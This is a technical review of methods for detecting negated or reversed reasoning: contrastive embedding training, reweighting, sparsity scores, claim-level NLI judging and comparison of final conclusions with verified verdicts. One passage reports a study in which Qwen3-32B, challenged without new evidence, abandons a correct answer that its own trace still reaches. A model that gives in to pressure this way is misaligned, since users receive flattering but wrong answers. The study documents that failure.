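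Liu and colleagues argue that the models confuse similarity with explanation. For Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between an assertion and its reason was 0.580 when the model wrongly accepted the reason and 0.547 when it correctly rejected it. This gap is small, since scores within each group vary by about 0.07 to 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen false acceptance would have a higher cosine than a randomly chosen correct rejection only about 62% of the time. Real explanations also had a higher average similarity than false ones, so similarity is a weak but valid clue that a reason is a real explanation. The figures fit the claim that models rely somewhat on similarity, but not that they rely on it heavily.

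### The newest models

Recent tests of negation give very different results for the same models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions that models had already answered correctly and asked them again with a negation added, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Gemma 3-27B, an open model, did best at 37%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

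To find out why, Yoon and colleagues studied the internal computations of four open models. They found that negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". When the original answer has strong support, the model may still give it despite the weakening. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly reports that models reacted internally to negation, yet chose the wrong answer far more often on negated prompts than on positive ones. Switching off the parts of the network that acted as shortcuts improved their accuracy.

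A month earlier, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, had reported perfect scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their questions consisted of rules such as "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true". These two rules allow two consistent outcomes, one in which e is true and one in which f is. Whether e follows depends on whether the reading of "not" requires e to be true in just one consistent outcome or in all of them. The prompt stated which of four readings to use, and solver programs calculated the correct answers.

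Both models answered all 480 of these questions correctly. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, answered 94.8% correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74% depending on the reading, and their answers changed on more than half of the problems when only the order of the rules changed.

Yoon and colleagues asked for a new answer that avoids an obvious one, while Bao and colleagues supplied all the facts and defined what "not" should mean. Comparing an output with a reference is closer to the second task, because the judge has both texts and doesn't have to produce an alternative. But neither study asked a model to tell a reversal from a paraphrase, so the perfect score may not carry over to that task. Wording can matter too, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy depending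 on whether a question expressed the same negation with a prefix or with the word "not".

### The cost of reading pairs

Reimers and Gurevych showed that cross-encoders are far too slow for large searches. Computing the cosine between two vectors of 1,024 numbers takes roughly 2,000 arithmetic operations. One pass through a BERT-sized model over 100 tokens takes about 20 billion, or ten million times as many.

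For a single output and its reference, the difference in computation is modest. If each text has 50 tokens and the reference's vector is already stored, the encoder processes 50 tokens and two-way NLI processes 200. The computation increases further when a check compares every step of a trace with every step of a reference. Two texts of 20 steps each form 400 pairs, so two-way NLI needs 800 passes. If the steps correspond one to one, comparing only the matching steps takes 40 passes.

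An LLM judge can read two whole traces in one prompt, but it is usually a much larger model, and its ratings can vary between runs. Baral therefore requested five ratings of every pair. The study paired each of the 373 clauses with an identical, an edited and an unrelated version, for a total of 5,595 requests.

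## Can contrastive training make embeddings notice reversals?

Contrastive training on sentences paired with their negations can make embeddings much more sensitive to negation, but it usually makes them worse at ordinary search. Encoders trained this way do much better on negation tests, including some that other researchers wrote, though the best of them still fails most items on the hardest test. The improvement extends partly to antonyms and hardly at all to changed numbers. The studies behind these results did not test reasoning traces.

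### What one triple teaches an encoder

To train an encoder to detect reversals, developers can give it triples, each containing an anchor, a paraphrase of the anchor as the positive, and a negated copy as the hard negative.

| Role | Text | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The tank is empty when the alarm rings. | – | – |
| Positive | Nothing remains in the tank by the time the alarm sounds. | 0.80 | 0.90 |
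| Hard negative | The tank is not empty when the alarm rings. | 0.95 | 0.70 |

For triple i in a batch of N triples, the *SimCSE* loss of Gao and colleagues is:

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ (exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ)) ]

Here hᵢ, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the hard negative. The sum covers the whole batch, so the texts of the other triples serve as extra negatives.

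Suppose the temperature τ is 0.05 and the other texts are unrelated, with a cosine of 0.2. Before training, the positive adds exp(0.80/0.05), or e¹⁶, to the sum, the reversal adds e¹⁹, and each unrelated text adds a negligible e⁴. The loss is therefore log(1 + e³), or about 3.05. With the cosines in the last column, it falls to log(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.02.

Without the reversal in the batch, the contrastive loss would have been close to zero from the start, so training on unrelated negatives alone can't correct a model that ranks a denial as more similar to the original than a paraphrase.

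The loss depends on the gap between the two cosines, not their level, so 0.99 and 0.79 give the same loss as 0.70 and 0.50. Training can therefore rank the texts for each anchor correctly without producing a single cutoff that works for all anchors.

### Contradictions as negatives, 2021 to 2023

Gao and colleagues took their triples from NLI data, with the premise as the anchor, an entailed sentence as the positive and a contradictory one as the hard negative. Adding the contradictions raised the correlation with human ratings on the STS benchmark only from 84.9 to 86.2 (where 100 is perfect), even though the *HEROS* tests showed that this kind of training reversed the similarity ranking of negated sentences and synonym edits.

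Tang, Kocyigit and Wijaya (2022), in *AugCSE*, repeated the experiment with other choices of positives and negatives.

| Positive | Hard negative | Score on the STS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | None | 81.2 |
| Entailed sentence | None | 83.6 |
| Entailed sentence | Contradiction | 85.6 |
| Contradiction | None | 79.6 |
| Contradiction | Entailed sentence | 67.2 |

Their appendix says that using contradictions as negatives "obtains almost baseline performance", but in the table that description better fits using them as positives. Using contradictions as negatives added 2 points, while using them as positives, which teaches an encoder that opposites belong together, lowered the score by only 1.6 points from the baseline in the first row. A developer who looked only at this benchmark could easily miss that an encoder had learned to ignore reversals.

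Harder contradictions didn't help in Tang and colleagues' experiments. An encoder they trained on *Adversarial NLI*, a dataset people wrote to fool existing models, scored 78.7 on the STS benchmark without contradictions as negatives and 76.0 with them. They found that the entailed and contradictory sentences in this dataset lie much closer to each other than to their anchors, and suggest that the training signals conflict. Reversed reasoning could cause the same difficulty, since a reversal and a correct answer are about the same problem.

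They also tried a more direct approach, using the original sentence as its own positive and a copy with words replaced by their antonyms as the negative. They checked how often the encoder placed an entailed sentence from *Adversarial NLI* closer to its premise than a contradictory one. Guessing would give 50%, and the share rose from 53.4% to 58.8%. Average accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 85.8% to 79.9%.

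Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) made the first large attempt to repair similarity metrics specifically, in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. They compiled CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half equivalent. Most of the negated pairs are Wikipedia claims and their refutations. To exclude refutations that changed more than the polarity, they kept only those pairs with a token Jaccard similarity of at least 0.55. A program negated further sentences from online reviews, and a paraphrasing model wrote the equivalent versions.

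NegMPNet is a version of all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular general-purpose encoder, trained further on these pairs and some human-rated translations. The training made the encoder much more sensitive to negation but lowered its average score on search tasks from 43.1 to 36.1.

Part of that loss may be an intended result of the training. The second-largest drop, from 46.5 to 19.5, came on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument. An encoder that moves opposites apart should do worse at this. But the score on a set of financial questions also fell, from 50.0 to 26.9, and that task doesn't involve finding opposites.

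### Hedged sentences as positives

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained the same base encoder on more varied negations. GPT-3.5 rewrote each anchor sentence in six ways. Four were negations: a negated verb ("is not flying"), an absolute negator such as "no" or "never", a negative prefix or suffix ("non-flying"), and a word with the opposite meaning ("is grounded"). The other two were hedged versions, such as "is reportedly flying", and served as positives.

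Removing rewrites that differed too much from their anchors left about 31,000 anchors. Pairing each of an anchor's four negations with each of its two hedges gave eight triples per anchor, or about 248,000 in total. This dataset is called HedgeTriple, and the encoder trained on it is HedgeMPNet.

In one example, contrastive training lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85. The original encoder gave the denial a higher score than the agreement, and training corrected the order. Since the agreeing sentence contains "no", the new encoder can't simply be penalising negative words.

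They tested the encoder mainly on two search benchmarks. Each item in NevIR has two documents and two contrasting queries, and the encoder must rank the right document higher for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. An encoder that misses the difference between the queries ranks the same document higher both times and always fails, so a score can fall far below chance. ExcluIR uses queries that exclude something, such as a request for an actor's films except a named one. It scores each query separately, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

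Truong and colleagues also trained encoders on only the negations or only the hedges, filling the other role with sentences from an older dataset, to find out what each half of the data contributed. The last two rows of the table use a reduced set of general benchmarks.

| Test | Original | Negations only | Hedges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 35.7 | 9.8 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR | 69.3 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 73.1 |
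| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 55.6 | 30.0 | 54.2 |
| Search | 48.5 | 30.9 | 48.8 | 34.6 |
| General average | 60.7 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 57.3 |

Truong and colleagues conclude that training on negations and hedges together works best, but training on negations alone did slightly better on average on the negation tests. Adding hedges mainly limited the losses on other tests. On the full set of general benchmarks, the combined training lowered the search score from 43.1 to 35.8 but the average only from 58.8 to 57.1, partly because classification improved.

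The hedges also create a risk for checks on instructions. The list of cues that GPT-3.5 had to use includes "may" and "should", so the training could teach an encoder that such words hardly change a sentence's meaning. Frias's deployed check did worst on this kind of edit, such as a change from "must" to "should". The list also includes "doubtful", "unlikely" and "impossible", so some positives may come close to denying their anchors.

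Even after this training, HedgeMPNet got 41% of the NevIR items right. Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model that processed the query and both documents together, got 74.0% right with no extra training. It is far larger than HedgeMPNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of processing the texts together, but it shows that most of these items are solvable.

### Re-weighting finished embeddings

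Cao avoids the damage to search by leaving the encoder unchanged. Cao assumes that embeddings already contain information about negation, and the method gives more weight to the dimensions that carry it. A developer can apply the weights when checking for negation and keep the original vectors for everything else.

The weights come from triples of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negated version N. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so we can calculate how much each dimension k helps to put the paraphrase ahead:

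vₖ = TₖPₖ / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − TₖNₖ / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

Cao averages vₖ over all the training triples and divides the averages by the largest one. With v̄ₖ as the result, the weight of dimension k is

wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

The method then multiplies each embedding by the weights, dimension by dimension, and computes the cosine. The constant a controls how strongly the method favours the useful dimensions. At a = 0, all the weights are equal and the ranking stays the same.

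Suppose an embedding has three dimensions that represent topic, wording and polarity. Let T = (2, 1, 0.5), its paraphrase P = (2, 0, 0.5) and its negation N = (2, 1, −0.5). The paraphrase has a cosine of 0.900 with T and the negation has 0.905, so the negation wrongly scores as more similar. The contributions vₖ are 0.085, −0.190 and 0.101. With a = 1, the weights are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.52, which raise the paraphrase's cosine to almost 1 and lower the negation's to 0.84.

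Most of the correction in this example comes from suppressing the wording. Setting only the wording weight to zero would also have fixed the order, with cosines of 1 and 0.88. The same could happen with Cao's real data, where the negated sentences are near-copies of the original and the paraphrases are not. The method may work partly by reducing the effect of shared wording instead of by detecting negation. A test with equal word overlap, like Frias's, could distinguish these explanations.

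These are the average results for eight general-purpose encoders. In the first row, the test is whether an encoder places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negated copy.

| Source of the weights | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS benchmark with simple negations | Held-out pairs of the same kind | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| STS benchmark with simple negations | *SemAntoNeg* | 58.6% | 61.0% |
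| 200 *SemAntoNeg* items | Other *SemAntoNeg* items | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| 1,000 *SemAntoNeg* items | Other *SemAntoNeg* items | 59.2% | 75.2% |

The gain on simple negation ranged from 0.9 points for one encoder to 6.9 for another. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about 1 point, a small drop compared with the losses from retraining.

The gain of about 15 points on *SemAntoNeg* is impressive for so few examples, but those examples follow the same pattern as the test items. Weights learned from simple negations raised the score by only 2.4 points. A developer would probably need examples of the particular reversals the check must detect.

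### Counting the coordinates that differ

In *SPARSECL*, Xu and colleagues look at the pattern of differences between two embeddings. They expect a contradiction to differ from the original text in a few clearly identifiable respects and match it in the others. If each coordinate of an embedding stood for one piece of meaning, most of the difference between two contradictory texts would lie in a few coordinates.

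They measure this with the Hoyer sparsity of the difference between embeddings h₁ and h₂, each with d coordinates:

Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length. With four coordinates, a difference of (1, 0, 0, 0) has both norms equal to 1, so its sparsity is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. A difference of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has norms of 2 and 1, so its sparsity is 0. Multiplying a difference by any nonzero number doesn't change its sparsity.

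Ordinary embeddings don't have this pattern. With a standard BGE encoder, the median sparsity was 0.212 for random pairs and 0.211 for both paraphrases and contradictions. That is about what noise would give, since a difference vector of 768 normally distributed random numbers has a sparsity of about 0.21.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to produce the pattern. They replaced the cosine in the contrastive loss with the Hoyer score, and used contradictions as positives and paraphrases as hard negatives. The median Hoyer score for contradictions rose from 0.211 to 0.632, while paraphrases rose only to 0.281 and random pairs stayed at 0.212.

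To search for contradictions, they add the two kinds of score:

F = cos(E(p₁), E(p₂)) + α · Hoyer(Eₛ(p₁), Eₛ(p₂))

E is an ordinary encoder, Eₛ is the specially trained one, and α is a weight tuned on separate data. The cosine finds texts on the same subject, and the sparsity, measured by the Hoyer score, picks out those that disagree. Because the Hoyer score need not be transitive, the combination can express relations that cosine alone cannot.

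They tested the method on ArguAna and on altered versions of two question-answering collections, MSMARCO and HotpotQA. For the altered collections, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage. Each search used one paraphrase as the query, and the correct results were the contradictions. The scores below are NDCG@10 for the BGE encoder, which is 1 when all the correct texts come first.

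| Collection | Cosine alone | Cosine plus sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Altered MSMARCO | 0.600 | 0.909 |
| Altered HotpotQA | 0.595 | 0.967 |
| ArguAna (real debates) | 0.658 | 0.704 |

The gain on the real debates is much smaller because ArguAna contains few paraphrases that could outrank the correct counterargument. The counterargument is often already the text most similar to the query, so cosine similarity retrieves it without detecting the disagreement.

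In the altered collections, every query has two other paraphrases competing with the three contradictions. If the search leaves out the query itself and ranks the paraphrases first and second, the contradictions come third, fourth and fifth. A correct text at rank r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1), so the score would be

(0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) ≈ 0.62

The actual scores for cosine alone are close to this. Cosine probably retrieved all the right texts but ranked them below the paraphrases, and the sparsity score then corrected the order.

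Xu and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding GPT-4 paraphrases of the arguments to ArguAna. They had trained a BGE encoder on the debates with ordinary cosine, and its performance fell from 0.471 with one paraphrase per argument to 0.228 with three. When they added the sparsity score, performance stayed almost constant, at 0.619 and 0.615.

Training with ordinary cosine to bring contradictions close and push paraphrases away did not help on the altered collections. The BGE score on MSMARCO fell from 0.600 to 0.564. This is unsurprising because, by the triangle inequality, two paraphrases that are both very close to the same contradiction must also be fairly close to each other.

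The experiment most relevant to a reversal check compared documents with a trusted text. Xu and colleagues added three contradictions of each selected passage to a collection, then used a correct paraphrase to find and remove them. On HotpotQA, contradictions made up 44.3% of the search results before the removal and 2.0% afterwards. However, the method removed the three highest-scoring documents for each passage, the same number Xu and colleagues had added. In a real check, the number of reversals is unknown and may be zero, so the method would need a score threshold.

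### Evidence instead of topic

A 2026 method tackles a related problem, in which a passage has the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, trained an encoder to find the passage in a clinical trial report that contains the evidence for a query. Their method, CERA, uses a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, cos(query, negative) − cos(query, positive) + 0.2)

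The loss reaches zero once the positive's cosine similarity is at least 0.2 higher than the negative's. The hard negatives are the five passages in the same report that a program rated as most subjective, on the assumption that factual evidence uses more objective language. Since they come from the same report, the encoder can't reject them by subject alone. An optional second loss trains the encoder to attend to the words that experts marked as evidence.

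After training with these negatives, the model ranked a correct passage first for 25.9% of queries, compared with 16.6% after training with ordinary hard negatives and 3.0% for the original encoder, Contriever. The 3.0% figure is probably too low, because Vargas and colleagues used the vector of Contriever's first token, but its developers trained it to average the token vectors.

CERA helps an encoder distinguish evidence from other text on the same subject, but the experiment doesn't test whether the encoder can detect reversals. For example, one query is about the effect of an anti-smoking programme, compared with no intervention, on knowledge about tobacco. A passage reporting an increase in knowledge and one reporting a decrease would both answer it, so an encoder could get a perfect score without distinguishing the two.

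### Reversals other than "not"

Anschütz and colleagues provide the most detailed results by type of edit. They took machine translations with a human reference and measured how much editing a translation lowered its similarity to the reference. A value near 1 means the edit lowered similarity about as much as replacing the translation with an unrelated one.

| Edit | Original encoder | NegMPNet |
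|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced number | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Replaced name | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Contrastive training increased the encoder's sensitivity to negation most. Its sensitivity to antonyms also rose, so that an antonym lowered the similarity score about a quarter as much as an unrelated text did. Replacing a number still had almost no effect, so a change from 5 mg to 50 mg would probably go unnoticed. The encoder became less sensitive to a replaced name, and in a separate test its sensitivity to swapped words stayed about the same.

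Anschütz and colleagues read the improvement on antonyms as a sign that the training taught more than the word "not". But many of the Wikipedia refutations in CANNOT were made with antonyms. When the researchers left the Wikipedia pairs out of the training data for a second metric, NegBLEURT, its sensitivity to antonyms fell from 0.38 to 0.10. Its sensitivity to negation also fell, from 0.93 to 0.35, so the smaller amount of data may also have contributed. They conclude that NegMPNet needs further work before being used directly as an evaluation metric.

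One of HedgeTriple's four kinds of negation replaces the main verb or adjective with an antonym, but none covers swapped roles or changed quantities. *SemAntoNeg*, which accounted for Cao's largest gains, covers only antonyms and "not".

The contradictions in *SPARSECL* are more varied, but many are much larger than a single reversal. In one, ice hockey becomes a non-contact sport on grass, in which players kick a soft leather ball. The results don't separate large changes from small ones, so we can't tell from them how well the sparsity score would detect one altered word.

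Embedding models may need training examples with swapped roles to learn to detect them. Tang and colleagues used sentences with subject and object exchanged as hard negatives, but they report the effect on grammar judgements and general benchmarks, not on detecting the swap. The older *PAWS* experiments are more encouraging, because they showed that encoders processing each sentence separately can learn a good deal about word order from hundreds of thousands of examples.

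### Texts by other authors

A method that works on its developers' own examples may fail on other people's, as happened with the repairs that Frias tried. Truong and colleagues found that NegMPNet's correlation with the correct labels on the test portion of CANNOT was 69.4, compared with 34.9 for the original encoder. But on NevIR it reached only 18.1%, still below chance, and on ExcluIR it fell from 69.3% to 46.8%. It did improve from 16.2 to 51.3 on a set of altered biomedical statements, so some of the training carried over.

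HedgeMPNet has better evidence of this kind, because other researchers built three of its four negation tests. Two of Truong's co-authors helped build the fourth, the set of biomedical statements. The encoder improved on all four, including CANNOT, where its score rose from 34.9 to 55.7. Truong and colleagues also checked for overlap between their training data and the tests and found no exact matches. They credit the variety of their negations, since NegMPNet and an encoder from Jina AI were trained mostly on simple verbal ones. That is plausible, but the training sets also differed in size and in their positive examples.

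Positives that are worded differently from the original sentence are a harder test. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied requests to chatbots. For "I want to order a pizza", an encoder should place "I need pizza" closer than "I don't want to order pizza". In a harder version, the positive only hints at the request, as in "I am really hungry". The language model Falcon generated training examples and OpenAI's models generated the test examples, so the encoder could not succeed just by learning one model's style.

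| Positive | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Another direct request | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| An indirect hint | 3.3% | 20.4% |

Training more than doubled the first figure, but only to the 50% that guessing would achieve. The second figure matters less for most checks, because being hungry isn't the same as ordering a pizza, so giving them a low similarity is defensible. The first figure measures something close to what a check has to do when a correct answer uses different words.

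Zhang and colleagues also showed that the gain depends on hard negatives. On a separate half of the data, the original encoder scored 22.5% with direct requests and the best version 53.3%. When they kept the generated positives but took all the negatives from existing requests, the score fell to 16.7%.

*SPARSECL* was tested less strictly. For each collection, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on texts from the same source, and for the altered collections, GPT-4 wrote the contradictions for both training and testing. They replaced the original passages with paraphrases so that the encoder couldn't rely on differences between human and machine writing. But the encoder may still have learned how GPT-4 typically contradicts a passage.

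### Long reasoning traces

None of these methods has results for reasoning traces, and most of the training texts are much shorter. About half of Truong and colleagues' starting anchors have fewer than 15 words, and only about a tenth have more than 30. NegMPNet and Cao's weights were both trained on single sentences. The passages in *SPARSECL* are longer, but they state facts and don't build an argument in steps.

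Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 20-step trace, training lowers the cosine between a step and its reversal to 0.39 and raises the cosine between a step and its rewording to 0.85, matching the values for the two sentences about global warming. Any two different steps still have a cosine of 0.6.

| Method of comparison | One step reversed | All steps reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of step cosines | 0.97 | 0.85 |
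| Cosine of the averaged vectors | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Lowest step cosine | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Both averages still rank the wrong trace above the correct one, even though the encoder now handles each step well. Only the lowest step cosine ranks them correctly. Better embeddings would therefore help much more with a check that compares individual steps than with one that compares whole traces.

The sparsity score would behave differently because Hoyer sparsity ignores the size of a difference. If a trace's vector were the average of its 20 step vectors and 19 of the steps were exact copies of the reference's, averaging would make the reversed step's difference 20 times smaller, though the score would stay just as high. But if the other 19 steps were reworded, their differences would spread over many coordinates and could hide the reversal. So the method might work on near-copies of a reference and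 fail on traces that a model wrote independently.

Truong and colleagues ran one test that involves reasoning, but it measured whether a model could still reason after training, not whether it could detect reversals. They trained Llama-3-8B on HedgeTriple by asking whether two sentences had opposite meanings. Its NevIR score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%. In most of the errors they examined, the equations were right but the calculations were wrong. Someone who trains a small LLM judge to notice negation should therefore check that it can still follow the arithmetic in the traces it grades.

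## How should a check for reversed reasoning be built and tested?

A check for reversed reasoning should compare individual claims instead of whole texts. It can use embeddings to find claims on the same topic, but it should use a model that processes both claims together to judge whether they agree. The check should also compare the final conclusions directly and use the worst result from any comparison as its overall result. Its developers should test it on real reasoning traces, using reversals and paraphrases that have equal word overlap with the originals.

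### Splitting the texts into claims

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested much of this design for answers based on source documents. Their system uses a language model to split each sentence of an answer into claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own and keep any negations, quantities, times and words such as "must". The model doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence the wording of the claims.

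The reference about the water tank contains six claims:

1. The tank holds 40 litres.
2. The pump removes 5 litres a minute.
3. Emptying the tank takes 8 minutes.
4. The alarm rings after 10 minutes.
5. 10 minutes is later than 8 minutes.
6. The tank is empty when the alarm rings.

The reversal has the same first five claims, followed by "The tank is not empty when the alarm rings". If the splitter dropped the "not", no later stage could find the error. The paraphrase is harder to split because "2 minutes afterwards" makes sense only with the sentence before it. The splitter should write "The warning sounds 2 minutes after the tank is empty". If it wrote "The warning sounds after 2 minutes", the result would falsely appear to contradict claim 4.

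### Pairing claims about the same matter

The check then embeds every claim and, for each claim in the output, keeps the two or three closest reference claims. Reversing a claim barely changes its embedding, which helps at this stage. The claim that the tank is not empty will almost certainly lie close to the claim that it is empty, and that is the pair the judge has to compare. The check uses cosine similarity only to choose which pairs the judge compares, so a high value doesn't count as agreement.

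Using embeddings to pair steps helps most with long traces. For two 20-step traces, comparing every pair of steps in both directions takes 800 NLI passes, and keeping only three candidates per step cuts that to 120. The tank example has only 36 pairs, so a developer could skip the embeddings and judge them all.

Some claims depend on several parts of the reference. For example, only claims 3 and 4 together imply that the warning sounds 2 minutes after the tank is empty. Yu and colleagues handle such cases by judging every claim a second time against the full source. This raised the share of faulty answers detected from 65.5% to 71.8% on one dataset, with almost no loss of precision (the share of flags that are right). On a larger dataset, it detected more faulty answers but also produced more false alarms, so the overall score stayed the same.

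### Judging each pair

A judge needs to know which question the claims answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built this into a method that estimates how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that entail each other in both directions. In the simplest version, if pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

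semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

If the tank is empty in seven answers and not empty in three, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If it is empty in all ten, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats each wording as a different answer.

Semantic entropy can't replace a reference, because a model that gives the reversed answer all ten times also scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. But a check can reuse their grouping test, in which the entailment judge receives the question along with the answers. "Paris" alone entails nothing about France, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital. Similarly, the tank paraphrase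 never mentions a pump, so it supports claim 2 only if the judge also receives the problem.

Two-way entailment is less reliable when answers differ in length. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found that NLI models gave correct answers of very different lengths an average similarity of only 0.29. A general-purpose encoder gave an average cosine of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on one key fact. These figures come from different kinds of pairs, so they don't show which method better separates agreement from contradiction. Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder that reads the question with each answer. Using it in existing uncertainty methods raised the best average AUROC for predicting wrong answers from 0.68 to 0.76, but this score doesn't measure how well the methods detect reversals.

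One remedy is to extract the short answer from each output and compare only those. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) adopted this method after testing several answers that correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added invented details. Two-way entailment had put them in separate groups, which made the model look unsure of the capital. The paper also found that adding the labels "Question" and "Answer" to the text made its NLI model reject nearly identical answers, so developers should test their format on identical pairs before using it.

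Entailment models also accept some pairs they should reject. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 answer pairs that a small NLI model had grouped together and found that 8% clearly didn't belong together.

The judge should distinguish contradiction from missing support, but the check should act on both. With GPT-4o mini as its judge, Yu and colleagues' system identified 40.9% of the answers that contradicted their source, compared with 27.5% for a single prompt to the same model. But the system flagged 92.0% of all faulty answers in that dataset, so it probably flagged many of the missed contradictions as unsupported. A check that acted only on the label "contradicted" would miss those answers, as well as weakened obligations.

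A stronger judge doesn't remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, the system flagged 99.2% of the faulty answers, but its precision fell from 78.1% to 66.3%.

### Comparing the conclusions

A correct calculation can still end in the wrong conclusion. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) proved which comparisons can detect this error. In their setup, a solver program answers a yes-or-no question and a second program verifies the verdict. A language model then writes a report that restates the verdict and gives a conclusion.

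Suppose the verified verdict is that the tank empties before the alarm. The table shows what three possible comparisons would find.

| Report | Restated and verified verdicts | Conclusion and restated verdict | Conclusion and verified verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It empties before the alarm, so it is empty. | Match | Match | Match |
| It empties before the alarm, so it is not empty. | Match | Conflict | Conflict |
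| It empties after the alarm, so it is not empty. | Conflict | Match | Conflict |

Only the last comparison catches both wrong reports. A monitor that compares only the two verdicts gets the same input from the second report as from the correct one, so it can't reject one without rejecting the other. A monitor that compares the conclusion with the restated verdict would accept the third report, which would be correct if the pump were slower.

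The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that a monitor needs access to both the verified verdict and the asserted conclusion. It assumes that the solver was given the right question and that the monitor reads the conclusion correctly.

Huang and Deng also show that a system able to make this comparison doesn't need the model's conclusion, because it already has the conclusion that follows from the verdict and can give the user that directly. A developer who can calculate the answer should also give it to the user directly.

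Reasoning models can make the second kind of error without a solver. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged their answers eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C when asked where tonsil tissue is found. When asked whether it was sure, it again reached C in its trace but answered D.

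With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, the trace still reached the right conclusion in about half of the cases where the answer first changed from right to wrong (50.7% and 50.0% on two multiple-choice datasets). With the mode off, it did so in 12.8% and 14.6% of such cases. But the model also changed its answer less often with reasoning on (12.0% of questions on the first dataset, compared with 30.1% with reasoning off). A correct trace with a newly wrong answer therefore occurred on about 6% of that dataset's questions with reasoning on and 4% with it off, a much smaller difference than the one between 50.7% and 12.8%.

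A language model labelled each trace's conclusion. To validate these labels, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 traces that the first model had labelled as correct despite a wrong answer. GPT-4o agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

A check that compared only the traces would miss these errors. Comparing the final answer with the reference would catch them, as would comparing it with the trace's own conclusion, which needs no reference. But a trace's conclusion, unlike a solver's verdict, has not been verified, so a conflict shouldn't trigger an automatic correction. When Li and colleagues regenerated the answers to match the traces, 13% of the changes on the first dataset were corrections and 56% did harm. They attribute this to the challenges, which had left both the right option and the suggested wrong one in the trace.

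### Judging the steps without the answer

The opposite problem is a faulty step that leads to a correct conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trusted answer helps a model find such steps. They collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 difficult physics questions. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but a false step. Eight language models then looked for errors in them, with and without the correct answer.

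Giving the models the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. They caught 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but 8.3 points fewer of those with hidden errors. The 95% confidence interval for the second change runs from a drop of 19.6 points to a gain of 3.0, so the study doesn't establish that the answer made them worse at finding hidden errors. The models caught more errors overall only because of the solutions whose wrong answers revealed the error. The rest of the improvement in balanced accuracy came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions.

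A program that only compared final answers would have scored higher than the models' average. It would have caught 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and flagged no sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888, but it would have missed all 24 hidden errors.

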